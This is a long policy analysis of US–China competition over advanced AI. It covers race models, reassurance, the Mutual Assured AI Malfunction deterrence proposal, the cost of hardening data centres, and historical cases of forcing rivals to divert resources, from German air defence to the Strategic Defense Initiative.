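A state that can see it is far behind tends to compete less, but one that only believes it is behind may take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. A restriction that leaves a rival unsure how far behind it is could similarly lead it to take more risks.

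*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn about a technology in steps. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. In one numerical example, the most powerful version carries an 11 percent chance of disaster and the version one step below it carries 1 percent. A laggard that deploys its basic version has to accept the 11 percent risk. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1 percent risk.

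Whether slowing the laggard makes the race safer depends on enmity and on how good a chance its basic version gives it. If both are high, the laggard gambles while behind and becomes more careful if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the basic version is poor, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the laggard does not gamble until it has caught up, so keeping it behind reduces the risk.

The most dangerous rival in this model is a hostile one that is behind but still has technology good enough to gamble on. The race might be safer if that rival were much further behind or not behind at all. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that outside countries could reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull away, but they suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

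Supplying the rival with safety technology can also increase the overall chance of disaster. In an example with low enmity, the laggard deploys its technology if the risk of its most powerful version is below about 17 percent. Above that, it waits, and the overall chance of disaster falls. A safety improvement that brings the risk below the threshold could tempt the laggard to deploy.

A leader could instead offer the laggard a trade. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range, so a measure that widens the gap might also rule out such a deal.

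### Dearer compute and fixed budgets

The models above treat a burden as lost capability. Chip controls work through the price and supply of compute, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models directly. When all competitors are alike and compute becomes more expensive for everyone, they become safer if and only if performance scales faster with compute than safety does. For example, if halving the compute spent on each cut performance by 40 percent and safety by 25 percent, the systems would be weaker but better protected for their level of power. If the percentages were reversed, they would be less well protected for their level of power.

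Chip controls raise costs for only one side. The paper's closest results concern the opposite case, subsidies to one competitor. Subsidizing the more productive competitor often improves overall safety more than giving the same subsidy to a less productive one. Subsidizing a competitor that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than the others often makes the race more dangerous. If burdens work the same way, a government cannot justify giving its own companies an advantage just because they are a little more careful.

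Race models are less informative about where a rival would find extra money. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's resources in advance, arguing that such races are too short for a state to increase its military budget much. Two of their examples fit this assumption poorly. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of US GDP by 1944, and NASA received over 4 percent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. Stafford and colleagues leave out the cost of effort. They expect most states to switch to other technologies before a research race becomes ruinous, and they had difficulty finding a single case in which research spending alone had imposed unsustainable costs. Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety, so a company that speeds up takes the extra compute from its customers.

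Models like these can show whether an argument is consistent and which assumptions it depends on. For example, the claim that a weaker rival makes the race safer holds if everyone can see the gap and the laggard cannot win, but it can fail if the laggard can gamble. Race models cannot show whether a Chinese company short of chips would cut safety research, customer services or neither, because that requires evidence about actual budgets.

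### Leaders that slow down

A leader can also try to change a rival's behaviour by holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. When the two are almost level, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be very harmful. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. Handicapping the laggard could therefore make the leader, but not the laggard, more careful.

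*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models catastrophe as a cost that falls on every player and finds that this cost cancels out of the decision to race. A state that expects its rival to take the same risk anyway gains no protection by waiting and gives up its chance to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, pausing does protect a state, because if it still wins, it wins safely.

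In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. Both firms race if the hazard is low, but racing is no longer stable if it is high. The stable pattern is then what they call pacing, in which the leader stops once it is too far above the threshold and the follower races until it catches up. The leader's pause reduces the danger without slowing the follower, since only the more advanced firm's position affects the danger. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

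Gan estimates that three racing companies would get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down part of the way, and the risk would fall by much less. Since Gan fixes the safety share, the compute that the other companies free up by slowing down would go to their customers. Even this partial slowdown depends on how the companies expect to divide the commercial prize.

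Gan's figures also suggest that speed matters more than safety budgets. If all three companies kept racing but raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. On these assumptions, a measure that slowed everyone's research might reduce the danger even if it also cut some safety work. However, the inputs come from an illustrative scenario, and the model cannot match the assumed racing speed if the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months.

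Barnett (2026) similarly concludes in *The Closing Window* that a state slowing down by itself risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification.

### Reassuring a rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a different kind of restraint, in which the United States still builds powerful AI but convinces its adversaries that it will not use it to threaten their survival. They mainly want to prevent a frightened adversary from starting a war before the United States can dominate it. They mention only briefly that the same fear might lead other governments to develop AI more recklessly to keep up, and they do not model spending.

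Race models show why such fear could matter. In the two-team example, reassurance means lower enmity. Halving enmity makes the leader as careful as doubling the gap does, and leaves the laggard three times as careful. The leader need only reassure the laggard, because the laggard's temptation to undercut limits the leader's precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, lower enmity never increases the risk. A less fearful rival would also have less reason to spend heavily on AI, the opposite of cost imposition's aim. The rival might put the savings into other weapons instead of safety research.

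Since an aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one, Patell and Guest look for commitments that are costly to break. Measures available soon include:

- sustained diplomacy
- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI systems should behave
- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action

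Other measures would need new technology or a large change in policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable key military assets after an American first strike.

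The largest obstacle to reassuring a rival is that AI might make domination enormously valuable. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a public commitment restrains an aggressive government only if its losses from breaking the commitment would at least equal its gains from domination. Spending money in advance does not provide that restraint, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too, to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A rival would also have to worry that American intentions might change under a new president or as the country gained power, and that the United States was hiding other AI systems. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if adversaries doubt that AI could make domination possible, or that the United States would want it. In that case, even a modest increase in confidence might be enough.

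Reassuring China would be harder while the United States uses chip controls to keep as large a lead as possible, the goal Sullivan set in 2022, because that lead is part of what China would fear. Reassurance can also backfire by revealing too much. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon announced new rules for secret AI weapons programmes or updated its directive on autonomous weapons, adversaries might conclude that such weapons were close and speed up their own programmes.

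## Threatened sabotage and the cost of protecting AI projects

A government that cannot or will not reassure its rival might threaten it instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a proposal around such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that could lead to dominance, and they think the threat of sabotage could deter anyone from attempting one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

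If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or it might lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so they have reason to act before the project succeeds. The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the state developing the system a chance to back down.

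MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how the threat of retaliation raises the gain needed to justify striking first. Suppose launching a nuclear first strike means a loss of 10, the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, and retaliation after a failed strike means a further loss of 100. The attacker breaks even only if victory is worth 120. If the damage from retaliation doubles, victory has to be worth 220. In the AI race that the paper models, nobody can retaliate, so MAIM would have to discourage racing by reducing the chance that a project survives long enough to benefit its developer.

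### The diversion claim inside MAIM

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three researchers at the think tank RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage is enough to deter a state, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, and so might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even a rival determined to pursue superintelligence despite the threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. The threat could therefore slow the rival even if no one carried it out.

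Hendrycks and colleagues write that burying data centres to protect them, for example, would take three to five times as long as building them normally, cost several hundred billion dollars and draw funds away from AI chips. If the money does come from chips, the AI programme itself loses the resources, and the rival's other military forces may be unaffected.

AI companies would spend some money on protecting their data centres even without any threat of sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an unprecedented concentration of value in these buildings, which makes them targets for insiders as well as foreign governments.

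### Should the threatening state want its rival to build bunkers?

Hendrycks and colleagues also favour states reaching an understanding not to fortify their AI projects. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. But if states kept to such an understanding, they would not spend money on bunkers, so the threat of sabotage would not divert their resources.

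Under Schelling's rule, a state should want protection to be unaffordable if it is sure its threat will deter a rival, and tempting but expensive if it has doubts. The price of protection matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival values superintelligence at 1,000 and its project costs 100. Hardening the project would give it a 60 percent chance of surviving sabotage, and a project that survives always succeeds. The rival picks the option with the highest expected value after costs.

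| Chance of survival without hardening | Price of hardening | Rival's best choice | Spent on hardening | Chance that the rival gets superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | Give up | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 150 | Harden and race | 150 | 60% |
| 20% | 600 | Race unprotected | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 150 | Harden and race | 150 | 60% |

With a 5 percent chance of survival, the unprotected project has an expected return of 50 and costs 100, so the threat of sabotage deters the rival from pursuing it. If the rival could protect the project cheaply, the threat would no longer work. The state making the threat therefore has good reason to want an understanding that limits such protection, as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses.

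If the rival has a 20 percent chance of getting superintelligence without protection, it races anyway. It will buy protection at any price below 400, so at a price just under that, it would spend almost four times the cost of the project on protection. But its chance of getting superintelligence would also triple. Making the rival spend the money therefore leaves the threatening state worse off, unless the spending slows the project a great deal or the protection works less well than the rival believes.

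The time it takes to build a bunker may therefore matter more to a rival than the money it costs. During those years, the rival either waits and falls behind or keeps working above ground, where it remains exposed to sabotage. Once the bunker is finished, the rival is protected and can spend its money on chips again.

Hendrycks and Khoja's position is mostly consistent if diversion is only a fallback. They expect the threat to deter, and they discuss a rival that races regardless only for the sake of argument. They also say that if a rival hardened its project despite repeated warnings, it would confirm its hostile intentions and others could justify stronger action. A defender of MAIM, replying to a critical essay, suggested that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre that a rival was trying to build. This would help preserve deterrence but give the rival less reason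 to build the bunker, and so reduce diversion.

A formal understanding would require diplomacy, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. For now, either country remains free to fortify its AI projects.

### The case for letting both sides protect themselves

By contrast, Mazarr favors hardening in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win with a first strike. He recommends that the United States promise not to attack Chinese AI projects and protect its own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more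 resilient, along with preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

By this reasoning, the United States could welcome Chinese spending on bunkers even if the money would not otherwise have gone to AI. The bunkers would be like the well-protected missiles in Schelling's model, which give their owner less reason to strike first. A supporter of MAIM, however, would see the same bunkers as preparations for a bid for dominance.

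The two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields well ahead of others, so that no country gains control in a single moment. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. The first country to achieve this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a rival's well-protected AI project is much more dangerous than a well-protected missile.

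### Can a state tell when to attack?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a system of sabotage threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Jason Ross Arnold doubts the first condition in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress may come from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025 because the Chinese company had needed much less money and infrastructure than they expected. A government could miss such a breakthrough. It could also see a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack needlessly.

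Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but blame the race itself. They expect MAIM to help, because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular. A state would need inspections to know when its threat applied, but could obtain them only if the threat were already credible.

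A follower with good information may still have little time to use it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates a follower's response window as the time it would need to catch up minus the time it needs to put a response into effect. If catching up would take ten months and a response seven, the follower has three months to act. Abecassis warns that a recursion could finish before rivals had identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

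It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as a red line, but they deny that deterrence needs a precise one. US generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

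Vague red lines could divert more resources, because a rival unsure which projects were at risk might protect several. But the rival might also conclude that the threat was a bluff and protect none.

### Escalation and cheaper defences

Carrying out the threat could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China could not assume that even a cyberattack on an American AI project would stay limited. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for signs of danger.

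Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that an agreed ladder would make them easier to manage. But a threat that persuades a rival to divert resources to good cybersecurity could undermine the ladder by leaving the threatening state with only its most dangerous options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

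A rival might also find cheaper protection than a bunker. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged its AI projects, and keep the projects' progress hard to judge. The defender of MAIM who replied to them called the promise of retaliation "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilizing. Such a promise would cost very little money, so a rival that relied on it could keep almost all of its research budget.

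Some projects might need little protection because they can recover from sabotage. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that training spread over many sites offers no single target.

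Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are much more exposed. Leading developers have lax security and need data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground, and other states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They argue that protecting against everything at once would make a project less competitive. Both sides could be right about different periods, since a project that is exposed today may be better protected or less centralized in a few years.

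### What protection costs

Delay is easier to price for a commercial data centre than for a secret state project. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its total value. If such a centre normally took two years to build, and building it underground took three to five times as long, it would open four to eight years late. At the same rate, the delay would cost at least $2 billion to $4 billion, not counting the cost of digging. A delay that long could also make a country lose a race to superintelligence.

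Building the bunker might displace fewer chips than its price suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, models the annual cost of a typical one-gigawatt American AI data centre by spreading each purchase over its working life. It puts the annual cost at 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 percent for facilities. An extra $10 billion of construction would therefore add as much to annual costs as about $5.4 billion of servers. A state that could borrow for the bunker would give up only about half as much computing hardware as the construction bill implies.

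Protecting a model's weights from theft is a separate problem, because a bunker does not stop an insider from copying a file. The talk *Security* explains a RAND scale of security levels that runs from level 1, protection against amateurs, to level 5, protection against a state that has made the project a priority target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Closing the gaps would require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and securing facilities and supply chains would probably take years. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works, adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. A sabotage threat could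 therefore cost a rival much more if it comes after the rival has built its data centres than if the rival can plan for it.

Engineers are already working on level 5 protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links and strict separation between systems. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets and for shielding against radio emissions. Developers might buy such protection for fear of theft even if no one threatened sabotage, so its full cost would overstate the resources MAIM diverted.

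Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose level 5 cybersecurity, because weaker security lets other states watch a project and disrupt it without using missiles, while anyone who prefers the race should harden data centres early. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who support MAIM, also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, who could benefit if weights leaked. They therefore have reason to want a rival's security to be strong enough to stop criminals but not a state.

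### Estimates and war games

No state has openly tested MAIM against a rival's leading AI project, so the evidence consists of arguments, estimates and games. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as proposed. These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and he does not separately estimate how much time or money the United States would lose by protecting itself.

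RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the United States and China. In the model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Repeating the game, or adding powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes, makes the rivalry less stable. The result follows from the payoffs the model assigns to each choice.

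Intelligence Rising is a war game in which typically four teams of people play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the developers' finding, from a 2024 paper, that governments which saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. So the prospect of sabotage did not always keep the leader from racing.

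RAND's Day After AGI exercises are about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match human abilities). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants discuss how to handle a crisis for US national or economic security, led by a simulated National Security Advisor. The exercises are meant to find out how the United States should prepare, so the format is better suited to studying American decisions than a rival's spending.

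The most direct evidence on sabotage comes from Abecassis, who describes tabletop exercises based on a superintelligence race and on the AI 2027 scenario. The American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides progressed more slowly, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development. He calls the sample limited, and his account does not separate the time players lost to attacks from the time they spent on defence. The exercises also omit some of the burdens of defence, since players do not have to pay for a bunker or justify chip delays to a legislature.

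## Historical cases: bombers, missile defence and false secrets

Unlike players in a war game, real governments have had to pay for protection, and some left records of the cost. Germany spent heavily on defence against Allied bombers in the Second World War. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built air defences against American bombers, looked for ways to counter an American missile defence programme, and bought misleading documents about an American nerve agent. Writers have presented each case as one in which one side led the other to waste resources. The questions about baseline spending, sacrifice, results and the acting side's own costs apply to all of them. It also matters whether anyone planned the diversion, because an effect noticed only afterwards is poor evidence that a government can produce one on purpose.

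### Allied bombing and German air defence

Allied leaders used their bombers mainly to destroy Germany's ability to fight, not to divert its resources. Winston Churchill wrote in September 1940 that bombers alone could provide the means of victory, by pulverising German industry. At Casablanca in January 1943, British and American leaders told their air forces to wreck Germany's economy and undermine civilian morale until the country's capacity for armed resistance was "fatally weakened". According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the Allies also planned to win control of the air before invading France in 1944. That required wearing down the German fighter force, so the Allies did intend part of the diversion that followed.

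For most of the war, the bombs did little to reduce German arms production. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) cites an official index that tripled between early 1941 and summer 1944. The index made the record of the armaments minister, Albert Speer, look better than it was, but much of the growth was real. British investigators later compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of output in the others. Their war production fell only about 6 percent short, because civilian industry suffered most of the damage.

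Air defence took a larger share of Germany's effort. Schelling cites the economist Burton Klein's estimate that active defence against air attack used up to a third of all German military production at the climax of the war. Later figures are consistent with this but measure different things. Harrison and Voth report that more than half of the 93,000 military aircraft Germany built after 1941 were fighters, and that from 1942 it kept more fighters in the west and over Germany than in the east. Speer recalled that air defence in 1944 took between a fifth and a half of German output of weapons, heavy ammunition, and optical and electronic equipment, depending on the product. He estimated that 1 million to 1.5 million people worked on air raid precautions and bomb repair. Harrison and Voth caution that it is hard to find a German source with a clear reason to tell the truth.

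Bombing accounts for only part of Klein's third, since Germany would have built fighters and anti-aircraft guns even if nobody had bombed its cities. The Survey puts the air forces' share of war production at 40 percent in Germany, 40 to 50 percent in Britain and 35 percent in the United States, whose cities no enemy was bombing. A VoxEU column puts building and arming aircraft at half or more of German munitions output throughout the war, and the ground forces' share at only about a third. Bombing therefore probably changed what the German air force did more than it changed the total spent on it. *The Bombing War*, a London Review of Books review of a history by Richard Overy, points out that German aircraft were better at supporting ground troops than at intercepting bombers. Germany lost some of their value when it recalled them to defend the homeland.

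German civilians made the first sacrifices, and by 1943 their consumption was already 20 percent below its 1939 peak. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that German industry had enough slack to move large numbers of workers to clearing rubble without losing much essential production. By Schelling's reasoning, neither the lost consumption nor the diverted labour gave the Allies much military advantage.

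The military sacrifice became obvious in 1944, when long-range fighters began to escort the bombers and 30 percent of German fighter pilots were dying each month. German air power was absent over the Normandy landings in June, and over Belarus that summer when the Red Army destroyed Army Group Centre. Harrison and Voth attribute both absences directly to the bombing. In *The effectiveness of the bombing*, the historian Tami Biddle also thinks the bombing helped Soviet forces, because Germany had to pull resources back from the Eastern Front.

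Germany also diverted resources to moving its factories out of danger. It relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, using more than 70 percent of the available construction materials. The new sites were less efficient and depended more on the railways. German sources estimated that dispersal reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between summer 1943 and early 1944. War production collapsed when the Allies began bombing the railways heavily later in 1944.

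Germany also built the kind of counter-threat that Schelling warned about. Its V-weapons were flying bombs and rockets that it fired at British and other Allied-held cities, and it spent about as large a share of its resources on them as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The V-weapons had few economic or military effects, so in hindsight the Allies could welcome this diversion, though they would have had less reason to if the weapons had worked better.

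The Allies suffered heavy losses to achieve these results. The Survey counts 79,265 Americans and 79,281 Britons lost in air action, along with more than 18,000 American and 22,000 British planes. Germany also lost about 40,000 aircraft, but the average Allied aircraft lost was more valuable and carried more men. In October 1943 German defences destroyed 62 of the 228 American bombers that attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, and the Americans suspended deep raids without fighter escort. German air commanders calculated that year that they could win the war of attrition in the air. The British dropped barely 50 tons of bombs for each aircraft they lost during most of 1941 and 1942, but almost 500 by autumn 1944. Until then the hardship differential probably favoured Germany, but the Allies kept going because they could replace their losses.

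The German air raids on Britain also diverted many resources. By 1941 Britain had 700,000 people working full time and 1.5 million working part time in air raid precautions and emergency services. Keeping resources at home left Britain weaker against German submarines in the Atlantic and against Japan in the Far East. British war production still rose, and Harrison and Voth judge the German campaign a clear failure.

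The Allied naval blockade is closer to an export control than bombing is, and Germany began preparing for it before it started. Fearing a repeat of the shortages of the First World War, the Nazi government invested in domestic iron ore, synthetic oil and synthetic rubber. It could not make Germany self-sufficient in food, and planned to take food from conquered land in the east. The British official historian W. N. Medlicott thought that fear of the blockade may have done more to defeat Germany than the blockade itself, because that fear helped draw Germany into war with the Soviet Union. The eastern war did consume German military power, but much of the harm fell on the people whose food Germany planned to seize, which makes it a bad way to exhaust an adversary.

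### American bombers and Soviet air defence

During the Cold War, American officials began to plan for a rival's reaction. In January 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, justified buying bombers partly by the cost to the Soviet Union. According to Ekman, the Soviet Union spent the following decades building defences against such aircraft, fielding more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns, and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of which could only intercept bombers. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense under Ronald Reagan, put Soviet spending on the surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion.

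Weinberger's total is less impressive when compared with American spending. Ekman estimated that the United States paid about $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, for its main bombers from the B-47 to the B-2 and the tankers that refuelled them. On these figures, the United States spent about $1.07 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on missiles to shoot down American bombers.

Ekman's total leaves out later modernisation, crews, bases and operations, and Weinberger's leaves out Soviet radars, guns and interceptors. A fair comparison would also have to exclude whatever each side would have bought anyway. The United States wanted bombers to deter a nuclear war and to fight one, and McNamara gave cost imposition as only one of several reasons. The cost of the strategy is therefore what Washington spent on any extra bombers to provoke a Soviet reaction, and nobody seems to have separated that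 from the rest.

It is just as uncertain how much the Soviet Union would have spent on air defence anyway. The strategist Stephen Rosen argued that the Soviet air defence command had enough power, and enough interest in its own growth, to get the money whatever the Americans did. If, as Ekman says, American bombers exploited Soviet paranoia, the Soviet government might have built an enormous air defence system even against a much smaller bomber force.

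It is also unclear what the Soviet Union gave up for air defence. In the decade before the Pentagon formally adopted competitive strategies in the 1980s, Soviet military spending exceeded American spending by 50 percent, and the Soviet Union gained a large numerical lead in many kinds of weapon. Air defence may have kept that lead from growing larger, but the rest of the Soviet military was still large. Thomas Mahnken, who edited a book on competitive strategies, noted in 2012 that nobody had published a detailed study of the contest between bombers and air defences, particularly one using Russian sources. Ekman calls it only "a qualified success".

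Andrew Marshall's 1972 RAND report, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, gave this kind of planning a general framework. American forces were leaving Vietnam, and the Pentagon saw its lead over the Soviet military narrowing. Marshall proposed treating the rivalry as a long contest over military strength, economic growth and international influence. Schelling's analysis makes it essential to forecast how an adversary will respond. Marshall asked whether Americans could learn enough about Soviet decision-making to predict how Soviet bureaucracies would react to particular American weapons programmes, and he answered with a qualified yes.

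Weinberger turned these ideas into an official programme, the Competitive Strategies initiative. He set up an office that reported directly to him and planned 15 to 20 years ahead. Its staff proposed an American move, predicted the main and alternative Soviet responses, and then planned an American answer to each. The general rule was to use lasting American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses. Weinberger cited the American lead in hunting submarines as a success, saying it had drawn disproportionate Soviet spending and led the Soviet navy to concentrate on defending waters near home instead of threatening the American coast. If he was right, the change in what the Soviet fleet could do mattered more than the extra spending.

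Making the Soviet Union spend was only one of several aims. Weinberger's annual reports to Congress in 1987 and 1988 did not explicitly mention imposing costs. His successor, Frank Carlucci, said the objective was to reduce the threat to the United States by influencing how the Soviet Union allocated its resources, not to bankrupt it. Schelling had argued for much the same aim.

Reviews of the initiative disagree about how much it achieved. John Battilega, writing on Soviet military thought, judged it probably effective for as long as the Soviet Union lasted. David Andre, who reviewed the initiative in 1990, found that the senior council overseeing it never advised the Secretary on any decision directly related to the long-term competition, and that the Secretary never made such a decision. The word "competitive" may have described programmes the armed services already wanted. By 1991 the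 Pentagon had dropped the term from its annual report.

An earlier attempt to anticipate the Soviet Union had turned out badly. In the mid-1960s McNamara expected it to build defences against ballistic missiles, and he responded by arming each American missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets. These missiles give an advantage to whoever fires first, because one of them can destroy several enemy missiles on the ground. Ekman says this unintended effect took over 30 years to remedy.

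### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to develop weapons, some of them based in space, that could shoot down Soviet ballistic missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Reagan presented it as a defence against missiles, and Daniel Goure conceded in a history of the Competitive Strategies initiative that SDI had no explicit connection with that initiative. A popular account nevertheless holds that the Soviet Union gave up the Cold War because it tried to match SDI and could not afford to.

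Moscow did plan a response. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. They show that the Soviet leadership approved two large packages of research and development on 15 July 1985. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, while SK-1000 covered space-based missile defences, anti-satellite weapons, and weapons that could strike the earth from orbit.

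Much of this work was already under way. The core of D-20 was the A-135 missile defence system around Moscow, which the government had first approved in 1978 along with its planned successor, the A-235. Another D-20 project, the S-550, continued an effort from the early 1960s to build a short-range interceptor. SK-1000 also combined new projects with others from the 1970s. Skif, a Soviet space laser for attacking satellites, dated from 1976. It received more support in 1984, most likely because the rocket that would carry it was nearly ready.

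The July decision gave some old projects more money and started some new ones, so SDI probably did raise Soviet spending. But the decision committed Moscow only to research, with the goal of having the necessary technology by 1995 in case the leadership later wanted to build a full system. Podvig finds that Soviet weapons designers welcomed Reagan's programme as an opportunity to promote their own projects. The total budget of the two packages would be a poor measure of what SDI cost the Soviet Union, because it would include work that designers had moved under a new heading. Announcements of Chinese chip funding can mislead in the same way.

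Soviet scientists had doubted from early on that SDI would work. A government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) lists ways Soviet scientists thought a missile could get past such a system, including spinning, burning its fuel faster and releasing decoys. None of these required the Soviet Union to build its own version of SDI.

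According to Podvig, the Soviet Union soon found ways to avoid a technological race and concentrated on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Some of those programmes still exist. This reaction was unfavourable by Schelling's test, because the United States had hoped to make Soviet missiles less useful and instead gave Soviet designers a reason to improve them. It resembles Schelling's example of the rival that switches to cheap, soft missiles.

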